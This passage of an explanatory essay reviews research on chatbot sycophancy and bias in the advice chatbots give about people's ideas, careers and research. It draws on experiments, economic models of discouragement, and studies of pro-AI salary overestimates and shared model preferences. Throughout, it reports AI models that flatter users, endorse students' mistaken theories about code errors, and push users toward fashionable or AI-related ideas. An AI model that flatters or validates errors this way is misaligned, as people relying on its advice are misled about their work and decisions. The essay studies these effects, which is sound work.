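| Slant of 10, both take the reply at face value | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Slant of 30, both correct for the usual 10 | 55 | 15 | 40 |

The bottom row resembles the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot. People used to a slant of 10 encounter one of 30 but correct for only 10, so they end up as far apart as they were without advice. In general, the gap changes by w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap], where w is the weight that users give to the corrected advice. The gap therefore widens only if the unexpected part of the slant exceeds half the original gap, or 20 stores in this example. The weight w is smaller when the AI's evidence is poor or when its slant varies unpredictably.

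The naive pair in the table, who take the reply at face value, also converge, because the honest evidence in the reply outweighs the slant. This weakens the argument, since the average convergence in the experiment is good evidence that people used the information, but not that they discounted the praise.

Differences between users are better evidence for discounting. People who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than people who used them less, as we would predict if experience had taught them what to expect. However, the weekly users also found AI conversations more useful, by 0.43 standard deviations, so they may have converged more because they gave the advice more weight.

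Users who expect an AI to be too positive can correct for this only if its replies still vary with the merits of the idea. They can adjust an inflated estimate of 40 down to 30, for example, but they can't judge an idea from praise that nearly every idea receives. Specific numbers and objections remain much more useful than compliments after users allow for the bias.

### Do people notice the slant?

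Some users expect sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes people who blame it on raters who reward agreement, or on companies that want to keep customers talking. But people who write about sycophancy have already noticed it, so their comments are weak evidence that other users expect it.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether beginners would notice strong sycophancy while they worked. They gave 24 undergraduates two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, and 10 to 15 minutes to improve each program. For one program, the students had a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken theories about the errors. For the other, they had a chatbot that corrected those theories. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received a hidden note identifying the student's misconceptions.

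Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. They spent about 47% of their working time relying on unhelpful advice from the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the corrective one. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When the researchers asked the students what differences they had noticed, twelve named none, five mentioned something unrelated such as formatting, and only seven described anything like agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. Some thought they had done worse because they had asked bad questions.

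Twelve of the students described everyday chatbots giving inconsistent answers to agree with the user. One explained that wrong information is easy to spot in a field you know well, but that they couldn't spot it in this task. The user in the discounting model also can't see how large the slant is in a particular reply, so she subtracts the average slant and, if the slant varies a lot, gives the reply less weight. That makes her right on average, but a beginner who knows that a chatbot agrees too readily still can't tell which piece of its advice is wrong.

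Experience with AI may still help. Bo and colleagues scored the accuracy of students' beliefs, weighted by confidence, from −100 to 100. Sycophancy lowered the score by about 22 points among lighter users of AI but only about 4 among heavier users. The heavier users were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, so perhaps people can learn to rely less on agreement without being able to describe it. The study had only 24 students, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's result for weekly users.

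The study's design made sycophancy unusually potent. The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to support misconceptions. They also encouraged students to present their own theories, because pilot studies had shown that the two chatbots behaved alike when someone just asked what was wrong with the code. This suggests that the engineer could guard against sycophancy by asking what might go wrong with a grain-store microphone before revealing that she hopes to build one.

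A chatbot's friendly manner may also weaken people's scepticism. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational chatbot made people less wary of machine-generated information, even when the information was badly wrong. If people discount a chatbot's praise because they generally distrust machines, they may discount it less as chatbots become friendlier.

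### Do people want more agreement?

Even users who have learned to expect today's slant could be misled if companies increased it, and companies would have reason to do so if users rewarded them for it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such reward. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot only 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also only 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, and the evidence for that difference is weak. The choice of model mattered more to participants, who were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

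An experiment by Hall and Hart seems to contradict this. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. People with the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People with the challenging one wrote longer, more developed replies and felt they had learned more. Lee doesn't give the size of these differences.

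In Hall and Hart's experiment, the ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more agreeable one. The results are therefore compatible. People may well prefer agreement to challenge, and the products they use may already supply about as much agreement as they want. That would limit the pressure on companies to make chatbots more sycophantic, but it would also discourage them from making chatbots less so.

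It is also unclear from these ratings whether people like agreement for its own sake or mistake it for accuracy. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a trial that could distinguish the two. In it, 800 American adults would answer multiple-choice questions and rate AI responses, with half learning the correct answer before they rate and half afterwards. People who know their answer was wrong but still rate a response higher for agreeing with it presumably want the agreement itself. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) examines whether the more sycophantic of several chatbot personas also get better ratings, and whether those ratings match what users go on to think or produce.

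Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 prepared opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its enhanced version. The set included models current in September 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. The comparison covers only first replies, so it could miss changes in long conversations or when models remember a user. The researchers also had to use a newer grading model for models added after April 2026, which could hide a small recent shift.

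The level of praise may change. In Cheng and Reshidi's theoretical model, a company benefits from slanting its answers even though users know exactly how it does so. But companies could also reduce the praise. Lee describes a simulation with eight AI models in which an instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut endorsements of delusions by 73.8%.

### Why a chatbot can both help and mislead

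In Batista and Griffiths's rule-discovery puzzle, people with an ordinary chatbot did far worse than people who saw random sequences. In Conlon and Schwardmann's thirty decisions, people with an ordinary chatbot did somewhat better than people with none. These results are compatible, because a slanted adviser can easily be worse than an impartial one and still better than nobody. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test an impartial chatbot, so the slant may have reduced the benefit to their participants. Batista and Griffiths had no group without AI, so their participants might have done just as badly alone. Bo and colleagues also had no such group, nor did Cheng and colleagues. Rathje and colleagues did, and found no significant increase in extremity from ordinary GPT-4o.

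The studies also differed in what people knew apart from the AI's replies. In the thirty decisions, participants had a complete description of the problem and knew their own preferences. In the puzzle, they knew only the opening sequence and whatever the chatbot showed them next. The students with faulty programs were in between. They could run the program and see its score, but many did not understand it well enough to work out why the score was poor.

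Whether the chatbot controls the evidence probably matters most. In the thirty decisions, the chatbot could choose which arguments to stress, but it could not change the tax rates or the price of cola, and its replies contained real information about both. In the puzzle, the chatbot produced the evidence itself, and ordinary models tended to produce sequences that fitted the user's guess. In the discounting model, such a reply is nearly all slant and contains little honest estimate.

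### From set tasks to a person's own project

Participants in the thirty decisions had held their leanings for only seconds and had a few dollars at stake. By contrast, an engineer who has spent a year on a microphone and told her friends about it may not want to hear that it won't sell. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may reinforce people's choices more when identity is involved. They found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between objective and subjective ones, but none of the thirty tasks involved participants' own ideas.

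A less obvious difference is who describes the problem. The researchers wrote the opening messages, so the chatbot began with a fair summary. The engineer writes her own, and she may leave out the rival device because she has never heard of it, or the failed prototype because it embarrasses her. The chatbot's estimate would then be too high even without flattery, and discounting the flattery would not correct the error, because it came from her description.

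The AI may also know much less about an untried project than about taxes or savings accounts. It can probably tell her what microphones cost and how existing sensors detect insects, and the convergence result should apply fairly well to such facts. But it may have little evidence about whether farmers will trust a new device. If so, her best response is to give its opinion little weight, but people can do this only if they can tell which of its confident statements are based on knowledge.

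Projects also last longer than Conlon and Schwardmann's four-minute tasks. They found no change in the effect across the ten tasks, but each task was a new problem. Someone who returns to one idea for months could be swayed a little more each time by slant they fail to correct for, or could learn from customers and failed tests how far to trust the chatbot. The discounting model covers only a single message, so it does not show which effect would be stronger.

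People are already taking AI advice on decisions of this size. Lee cites a South Korean government survey in which 449 people had used generative AI for mental health or counselling. Of these, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The figure does not show how many were already leaning that way before they asked.

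## The view that encouragement helps and discouragement costs more

If the engineer builds her microphone and no farmer wants it, she is left with unsold microphones and everyone who knows her hears about it. If she drops a good idea after a lukewarm reply from a chatbot, nobody, including her, finds out that it was good. People who favour encouragement think this imbalance misleads everyone about which losses are bigger. They believe that people try too few ideas and that an overly enthusiastic model does less harm than an overly doubtful one.

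### Errors that nobody corrects

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the underlying mechanism the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Someone who overrates an option keeps choosing it and soon discovers the mistake, while someone who underrates it stays away and so doesn't get the experience that would correct them.

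*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect occurs even when people don't give up completely. Suppose an option's payoff averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A person tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above zero, but only once more if they didn't. If the first two averaged +1, the expected average after ten more tries is about +0.17. If they averaged −1, the expected average after one more try is about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts are followed by fewer tries that could correct them, so the final average has a mean of −0.14 and is negative for about 59% of people. The bias grows as payoffs become more variable, so it is a particular problem for people judging original projects.

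Careful reasoning removes only part of the problem. Estimates that are updated by Bayes' rule and allow for the small sample will be right on average across many people and options. But in Denrell's standard case, where payoffs and prior beliefs are bell-shaped, most people who reason this way still end up with too low an opinion of the option. Their low opinions are balanced in the average by the high opinions of a minority who persisted.

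A chatbot's verdicts could go uncorrected in the same way. Imagine 50 people with good ideas and 50 with bad ones, all of whom obey a chatbot that judges correctly 80% of the time. It wrongly encourages ten people and wrongly discourages ten. A year later, the first ten have failed and can complain, while the other ten have nothing to complain about. A developer who collected these outcomes to improve the model would see ten cases of overpraise and none of excessive doubt, and would probably make the model harsher. (Immediate thumbs-up ratings push the other way, as OpenAI learned with GPT-4o.)

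Giving up an idea can also deprive a person of the experience needed to judge the next one. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, model someone who faces a series of related opportunities. Each one they accept makes their later judgements more precise, and each one they reject erases what they had learned. The model overstates this loss, since an engineer who skips one sensor still remembers how to build the last. But someone who has been talked out of three hardware projects knows little about whether a fourth would work.

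This explains why underestimates persist, but it doesn't show that people underestimate their ideas to begin with, or that they pursue too few projects overall. People also sometimes learn that an idea they dropped was good, as the engineer would if a rival brought out a grain-store microphone two years later and sold thousands. Underestimates should therefore persist most for unusual ideas, which nobody else is likely to try.

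### Projects that look easier than they are

The economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason to think that people undervalue difficult projects. The main example in *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) is a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what was then East Pakistan. The mill began work in 1953 and relied on local bamboo for about 85% of its raw material. In the mill's seventh year the bamboo flowered, which happens once every 50 to 70 years, and died. The managers imported pulp, organised the collection of bamboo from villages across the province, cut other timber and began testing faster-growing plants.

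Hirschman argued that the planners would probably never have taken on the project had they known what was coming. People underrate their own inventiveness because they can't foresee it, so they must underrate the difficulties by about as much to attempt what they are able to do. He called whatever conceals the difficulties the hiding hand. When the difficulties can't be hidden, he thought, exaggerating the benefits can also lead people to try, and so prevent what he called a "less visible, but nonetheless real, disaster: missed opportunity".

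When a chatbot answers an engineer's new idea with a long list of obstacles, the list may make the project look worse than it is, even if every item on it is true. A model can describe known obstacles much more easily than solutions the engineer hasn't invented yet.

Hirschman called self-deception a crutch for people with little experience of solving problems. He warned that it makes major failures more likely and hoped they would not need it for long.

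In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 projects in 104 countries, mostly dams, railways, roads and other infrastructure. Hirschman had studied 11. If the hiding hand usually worked, unexpectedly high costs would come with even larger unexpected benefits. But costs averaged 39% above estimates, and benefits averaged 10% below. Among the 327 projects with data on both, benefits exceeded their forecast by more than costs did in only 22%. In the other 78%, planners had been too hopeful and ingenuity hadn't made up for it.

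Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, notes that even Lavagnon Ika, who defends Hirschman on other points, calls the paper mill a disastrous failure. Ika asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects from memory and found Hirschman's pattern four times as common as its opposite. Flyvbjerg objects that people remember their projects too kindly, and that Ika counted four of the seven points on the rating scale as success. Flyvbjerg has the stronger case, because measured costs and benefits are better evidence than recollections.

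His data, though, cover only projects that somebody approved, so they can't show how many worthwhile dams or railways planners gave up on. That gap matters most for this view. The data also measure how projects did against their forecasts. A project expected to cost 100 and bring in 200 counts against Hirschman if it ends up costing 140 and bringing in 180, even though it was still worth doing. The data do undermine the hope that people who start a project unaware of its difficulties will usually overcome them. A chatbot that tells the engineer not to worry because she will find a way is probably giving her bad advice.

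A half-built dam is also hard to abandon, whereas the engineer can stop after a month. Overoptimism does less harm when a person can quit early, provided the chatbot doesn't persuade her to continue.

### Founders who lose while others learn

A project that fails for its founder can still be useful to everyone who watched it. In 2001, the economists Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch built a model based on this possibility, starting from the idea of an information cascade.

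Suppose several engineers decide in turn whether to make insect sensors. Each runs a private test of the market that gives the right answer two times in three, and each can see what earlier engineers chose but not their test results. The first follows her test. If the second engineer's test contradicts the first one's choice, the evidence is evenly balanced and he flips a coin. If the first two both build, the third does best to build too, even if her own test is unfavorable. The same is true of everyone after her, so their tests no longer affect their choices. One wrong test and one coin flip can therefore lead every later engineer to make the same mistake.

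The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) shows that slight overconfidence can make mistaken cascades less likely. If the second engineer trusts his own test slightly too much, he follows it when it contradicts the first engineer's choice, instead of flipping a coin. As long as the others know he is overconfident, his decision always reveals his test result to them. When each test is right two times in three, the chance that the third engineer joins a mistaken cascade falls from 22% to 11%, and her chance of choosing correctly rises from 70% to 74%.

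His overconfidence does him no harm, because the coin was no better than his test. Stronger overconfidence does make an engineer less likely to be right. If the first two engineers have both revealed favourable tests and the third trusts her own unfavourable one, she will be right one time in three, when copying them would have made her right two times in three. But everyone after her has three test results to go on. Bernardo and Welch called such people entrepreneurs, and proposed that overconfidence survives because groups that contain some of them do better.

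A group needs only a small number of people who ignore the crowd. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) prove in *How fragile are information cascades?* that, in a closely related model, the best number grows with the logarithm of the group's size. A group of a million needs only about twice as many as a group of a thousand. They also point out that in Bernardo and Welch's version, mild overconfidence still leaves some chance of a permanent mistake, which only people who rely entirely on their own information eliminate.

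This is weak support for chatbots that praise everybody. The group benefits because the overconfident person acts on something only she knows. If a hundred engineers build sensors because the same chatbot called the idea exciting, others can't learn anything about the engineers' private tests from their choices. Encouragement helps the group when it gives someone the confidence to act on her own evidence. A chatbot could do this by asking what she saw in the grain stores that made her think of a microphone. Others must also be able to see what she did, but failed projects often go unreported.

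### When the AI's verdict is discouraging

Discouragement may be more than a minor problem, even though chatbots tend to agree with people. People also ask models to score ideas, rank them, or compare them with the model's own, and these judgments can be harsh even when they are politely worded.

Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, found that automatic originality scores can put human ideas at a disadvantage. They used answers from 81 Italian psychology students, who had three minutes per object to say aloud as many unusual uses as they could for a shoe and a fork. ChatGPT-4o received the same instructions in 81 separate chats. The students produced about a quarter of the 4,813 ideas. Two trained raters, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored their originality from 1 to 5. On average, they rated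 the more creative half of the students highest, ChatGPT-4o second and the less creative half lowest, but the averages were close, between 1.96 and 2.11.

OCSAI and CLAUS, two language models trained on human originality ratings, then rated the same ideas, as did ChatGPT-4o itself. All three ranked ChatGPT-4o's ideas above those of both groups of students.

The researchers suspected that the extra detail in the machine's answers was responsible, so they cut every answer down to its core idea and ran the automatic scorers again. One example from earlier work proposes filling a shoe with sand, pebbles and a tiny rake made of toothpicks, and its core idea is "Portable Zen Garden".

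| Scorer | Version scored | ChatGPT-4o's ideas | Less creative students | More creative students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCSAI | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Full answer | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

The more creative students now scored highest with every scorer, although their lead with OCSAI was small enough to be due to chance. ChatGPT-4o's ratings of its own ideas fell by 1.43 points.

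The reversal is less complete than it looks, because the comparison favors the students. It sets only their more creative half, as determined by each scorer's own marks, against all of the machine's ideas. With both halves of the students weighted equally, their core ideas average 2.41 to the machine's 2.06 when ChatGPT-4o scores them. The two are level with CLAUS, and the machine still leads with OCSAI, 2.77 to 2.63. Detail clearly inflated the machine's scores, but it may not explain all of the machine's advantage. An earlier study that Domanti and colleagues cite found that OCSAI still scored machine-written ideas higher after the same trimming.

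They worry that such scoring could discourage people from starting creative work at all, which other researchers have called "shut down". This is a conjecture, since no student saw a score, but it is plausible because people decide early whether to pursue an idea, when it may be only a sentence long. If the engineer types "a microphone that hears weevils" and asks the chatbot to compare it with its own suggestion, which includes components and a sales plan, her idea may be rated lower because it is shorter. She could guard against this by asking for both ideas in one sentence each. However, uses for a fork are very different from business plans, and newer models may score differently.

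### What cheap testing changes

An early verdict on an idea, whether from a person or a model, is a substitute for trying it, so people need the verdict less when the idea is easier to try. Mathematics now offers an extreme example. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in October 2026, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

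Some of these results would have seemed unpromising to pursue. One is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about prime numbers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens describes it as something "that I thought was complete science fiction". An adviser who shared that opinion might sensibly have steered a doctoral student towards another topic, but someone with a model to do the work could simply try it.

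An attempt costs little, though the published figures are rough. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of results, puts the total cost of finding ten solutions at about $2,000, counting only problems the model solved. Epoch AI, which tests AI systems on 68 open problems, allows each system $300 per problem by default, whether or not the system succeeds.

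Whether it makes sense to discourage an attempt depends on how much the attempt costs, even if the accuracy of the screening stays the same. Suppose someone had screened the 4,000 problems beforehand with a method that correctly sorted 80% of the solvable ones and 80% of the rest. It would have ruled out about 2,980 problems, including 74 of the 372 on which the model made progress, avoiding 40 attempts for every result lost. At $300 an attempt, the screen saves $12,000 per lost result, which is a bad trade if a result is worth more than that. If each attempt instead takes a researcher two years and costs $200,000, the same screen saves $8 million per lost result, and most funders would be glad to have it.

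Most projects lie between these extremes, and many have a cheap first stage. In the earlier example, the microphone was worth 100 if it succeeded and cost 8 to build, so the engineer needed at least an 8% chance of success. Suppose she can first test the idea by leaving a borrowed recorder in a grain bin for a weekend, at a cost of 0.5, and that every good idea would pass this trial, along with one in ten bad ones. The trial is then worth running if her chance of success is above about 1.4%. A discouraging reply that lowers her estimate from 10% to 5% would rule out building the microphone right away, but she should still run the trial.

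Mathematics is unusually suited to this approach because people can check a proof without waiting for real-world results. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof that a computer can check. It takes years to learn whether farmers will still be using the microphone after three harvests, or whether a long clinical study, a novel or a company that needs a factory was a good idea, even if AI speeds up the design or the first draft. An early verdict still matters a great deal for such projects, and the hot stove effect does the most damage to them, because few people will spend years checking whether the discouragement was right.

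Hirschman noticed a risk in early tests. He thought people work hardest on a difficulty once they have committed money, effort and pride, so the same trouble may end a young project but only delay an older one. He compared two colonial projects in East Africa that ran into similar financial trouble. The administrators abandoned a groundnut scheme after a few years, and nothing remained of it. The Owen Falls power station in Uganda also had lean years, but its managers found new customers in Kenya and it survived. Hirschman admitted that survival didn't prove the station had been a good investment. If the weekend recording fails because of a noisy fan, the engineer may drop an idea that a better microphone would have saved. Encouragement to try once more could then help, as long as the next try is also quick and cheap.

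### Who needs the encouragement

Whether encouragement helps depends on whom it reaches. It helps if it persuades people to try good ideas they would otherwise have abandoned. These people needn't succeed often. With the numbers from the microphone example, encouragement is worthwhile as long as more than 8% of the people it persuades to build succeed. But if it mostly reaches people who were going ahead anyway, the benefit disappears, and it may keep them at a failing project for longer.

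Many founders already seem confident enough. In a survey of 3,000 entrepreneurs cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Kryptonite of Smart Decisions?*, 81% put their chance of success at 70% or higher, and a third put it at 100%. About half of new American companies fail within five years. This is a serious objection to encouraging founders, but it has the same gap as the data on dams, because the survey left out people who had talked themselves out of becoming entrepreneurs. Studies of inventors and founders who received discouraging assessments can provide more evidence about them.

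The MIT group's experiment on sycophancy may help separate the two kinds of people. LaMontagne reports that the researchers are varying the AI's flattery and measuring participants' initial confidence. The researchers, who have no results yet, suggest that a hesitant new employee might benefit from more reassurance and an experienced manager from plain facts.

Today's chatbots may give the most encouragement to the people who need it least. A model that agrees with its user encourages an engineer who is confident in her microphone and gives one who doubts hers reasons to stop. The doubter might still end the conversation slightly more willing to try, if she responded like the average participant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. But she would have heard more arguments for giving up than for going on.

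## The view that models favour the same kinds of ideas

Someone who knows that chatbots flatter can correct for it, but a chatbot's preference for certain subjects is harder to correct for. Suppose the engineer has learned that her chatbot overstates an idea's chance of success by 10 percentage points on average, so she subtracts 10 from each estimate. The overstatement is 15 points for devices that use AI and 5 for studies of old records. Her microphone would use machine learning to recognise the insects. If the microphone and the records study each have a 30% chance, the chatbot estimates 45% and 35%, and she corrects these to 35% and 25%, which are right on average but each wrong by 5 points.

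A model's preference for certain subjects pushes all its users towards those subjects, while flattery pushes them in different directions because it follows what each of them already wanted. People who hold this view think that even if the average amount of praise did no harm, models could still steer thousands of users towards the same few kinds of project, which could narrow what a community explores.

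### Tilts, errors and shared tilts

A model has a tilt if it consistently favours some kinds of idea over others. The tilt is an error only if the model overrates the ideas it favours. For example, a model that rates safe bridge designs above unsafe ones has a tilt but makes no error. Other models may not share the tilt, and if two popular models have opposite tilts, they won't push all their users towards the same kinds of idea.

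Models can share preferences even on questions with no wrong answer. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and invented cities, using 50 wordings of the same question. All five favoured larger numbers, choosing the larger of each pair 70% to 79% of the time. They also preferred names that were more popular for babies born in 2020.

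Small changes in the question sometimes made a preference appear or disappear, often for no reason the researchers could see. If preferences between projects are as fragile, two engineers who word the same question differently could get different advice. The models would then push people in one direction less than the models' average preferences suggest.

### Advice about careers, startups and strategy

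The clearest preference found so far is for AI itself. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models 100 questions, such as what the five best startup ideas or fields of study are at the moment. AI appeared in 75% of the resulting lists, usually in first place. It was in 99% of the lists for both startups and study, 61% for careers and 41% for investments. Individual models included AI in 57% to 86% of their lists.

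This doesn't show that the models are biased, because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such a list. AI may be one of the five best fields to study. The questions also asked what was best or most promising "right now", and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other work in which such wording makes models recommend AI more often. To find an error, they needed questions with recorded answers, so they used salaries.

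The researchers took 1,002 AI jobs from American visa applications and matched each with another job in the same year, occupation, state, industry and pay level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, and all 11 models overestimated it by more for the AI jobs. They then swapped the job titles in 495 of the pairs, leaving every other detail unchanged. An AI title alone raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. The AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7% more, so the models overstated the relative pay of AI jobs by about 7% (1.102 ÷ 1.027 = 1.073).

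The benchmark may make the models look more biased than they are. Trabelsi and colleagues compared the predictions with the prevailing wage, which in these applications is a standard rate for the occupation and area. That rate may leave out part of what employers pay for AI skills.

A separate test doesn't have that problem. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates a college programme awarded in a year. Relative to the actual numbers, their estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes. The gap fell to 15% among programmes with a record from the previous year, so much of the exaggeration probably concerned new programmes, where the models had less information. They would also have no record to use when judging a new project.

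A 7% exaggeration is small, but all 11 models exaggerated in the same direction, so people close to a decision would get much the same push whichever model they asked.

Models also tend to favour fashionable ideas when they give business advice. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that researchers put seven models through 15,000 simulations in which they chose between two strategies, such as using technology to replace workers or to assist them. The models usually favoured the same answer, and in many cases they kept to it when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina, one of the researchers, compares the models to a junior consultant who repeats what is popular.

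A model giving the same advice every time is stronger evidence of error than a model giving that advice often. If some companies should replace workers and others should assist them, a model that gives both groups the same advice must be wrong about one of them. This argument holds only if the simulated companies differ enough to need different advice.

Models don't always follow trends, however. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) found that most of the models it tested on investment preferred to bet against a stock's recent performance. Four of the models clearly favoured some stock market sectors over others, and two showed no significant sector preference.

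### Which research topics score well

In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals, using the four-star scale with which Britain assesses its universities' research. To look for favoured topics, Thelwall then compared the words in articles that scored above the median with those in articles that scored below it.

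GPT-OSS-120B tended to give high scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells, and low scores to articles about surveys, patients and students. The word "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the titles and abstracts in the higher-scoring half and 3.2% of those in the lower-scoring half. The word "questionnaire" appeared in 1.8% and 5.3%, respectively. Some of these patterns held within single journals, so a preference for more selective journals can't be their only cause. The word most strongly linked to a high score was "we", which has nothing to do with topic.

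These differences may reflect real differences in quality. Human experts in the British assessment also gave lower marks to education research and to qualitative studies. Thelwall had no expert scores for these articles to check against.

Thelwall avoids this problem by comparing the models with each other. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively high scores to virus research, and Gemma 3 27B to machine learning. If, for example, one model scores the average virus article 0.3 stars above the average machine-learning article and the other scores it 0.1 above, at least one model is biased, because the true difference in quality can't be both. But the true difference could be 0.3, 0.1 or something else, so the comparison doesn't show which model is wrong, or whether both are.

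This method can't detect a bias that both models share. The two mostly agreed, including in giving surveys low scores, but that is equally consistent with both being accurate and with both making the same mistake. Shared mistakes would push everyone the same way, and finding them requires an outside standard, such as the salary records Trabelsi and colleagues used.

Thelwall also found that each model's preferences changed with how much of the article it was given. GPT-OSS-120B rated machine-learning articles relatively more favourably when given only the title and abstract than when given the full text. An idea typed into a chatbot is closer to an abstract than to a finished article, so this difference could add to the advantage of AI projects when people are deciding what to work on.

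### Choosing between two next steps

Published articles are finished work. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) came closer to testing how models choose which ideas to pursue by asking eight models what a research project should do next. They built 80 pairs of options from 19 recent machine-learning papers. Each pair had one next step recommended in the source paper and one plausible alternative taken from a similar paper.

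In one pair, the project had found an efficient way to adapt a language model by training a small addition to it and leaving the model itself unchanged. On mathematics and science tests, the method did at least as well as ordinary retraining, with 59% less data. The project's own plan was to build the method into the systems people already use to run and train models. The borrowed option was to test whether it still worked at larger scale and on other problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro chose the further tests on the grounds that the project's plan was mere engineering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the project's plan on the grounds that it would prove the method useful in practice. Either could be a sensible next step, so a model that rejects the project's plan is not necessarily wrong.

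Models often favour whichever option comes first or last, so Trehan and Chopra showed each pair in both orders. They counted a model as aligned with the authors if it chose their option both times, stably divergent if it chose the borrowed option both times, and unstable if its choice changed with the order.

| Model | Aligned with authors | Stably divergent | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
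| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Coin flips | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

When Trehan and Chopra changed the question, between 67% and 81% of the stable divergences remained, depending on the change. Most of the rest became unstable rather than switching to the authors' choice. When the models were asked to predict what the authors would choose, 114 of 157 divergences remained and only 11 switched. So the divergences were not simply cases where the models could predict the authors' choice but picked something else.

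In a small pilot, ten people, most of them with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, made 95 choices on 23 of the pairs and picked the authors' option 61.1% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so their result can't be compared directly with the table. Counting each order separately, the average model picked the authors' option about 64% of the time (54.7% plus half of 18.9%), because an unstable model picks it in exactly one of the two orders. On this rough comparison, the models agreed with the authors about as often as the people did.

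### How alike the models are

On average, two models' choices fell into the same category (aligned, divergent or unstable) on 61.9% of Trehan and Chopra's pairs. If the models had chosen independently, with the same overall percentages as in the table, two of them would have matched on about 40% of the pairs by chance. Both models stably preferred the borrowed option on 15.6% of the pairs, compared with about 7% expected by chance.

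The models' preferences therefore overlap more than they would by chance, but they are far from identical. At least one model stably preferred the borrowed option on 45 of the 80 pairs, but all eight did so on only three. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI, agreed most often, at 80%. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed least, at 51.2%. An engineer who wants a second opinion would probably do better to ask a model from a different company.

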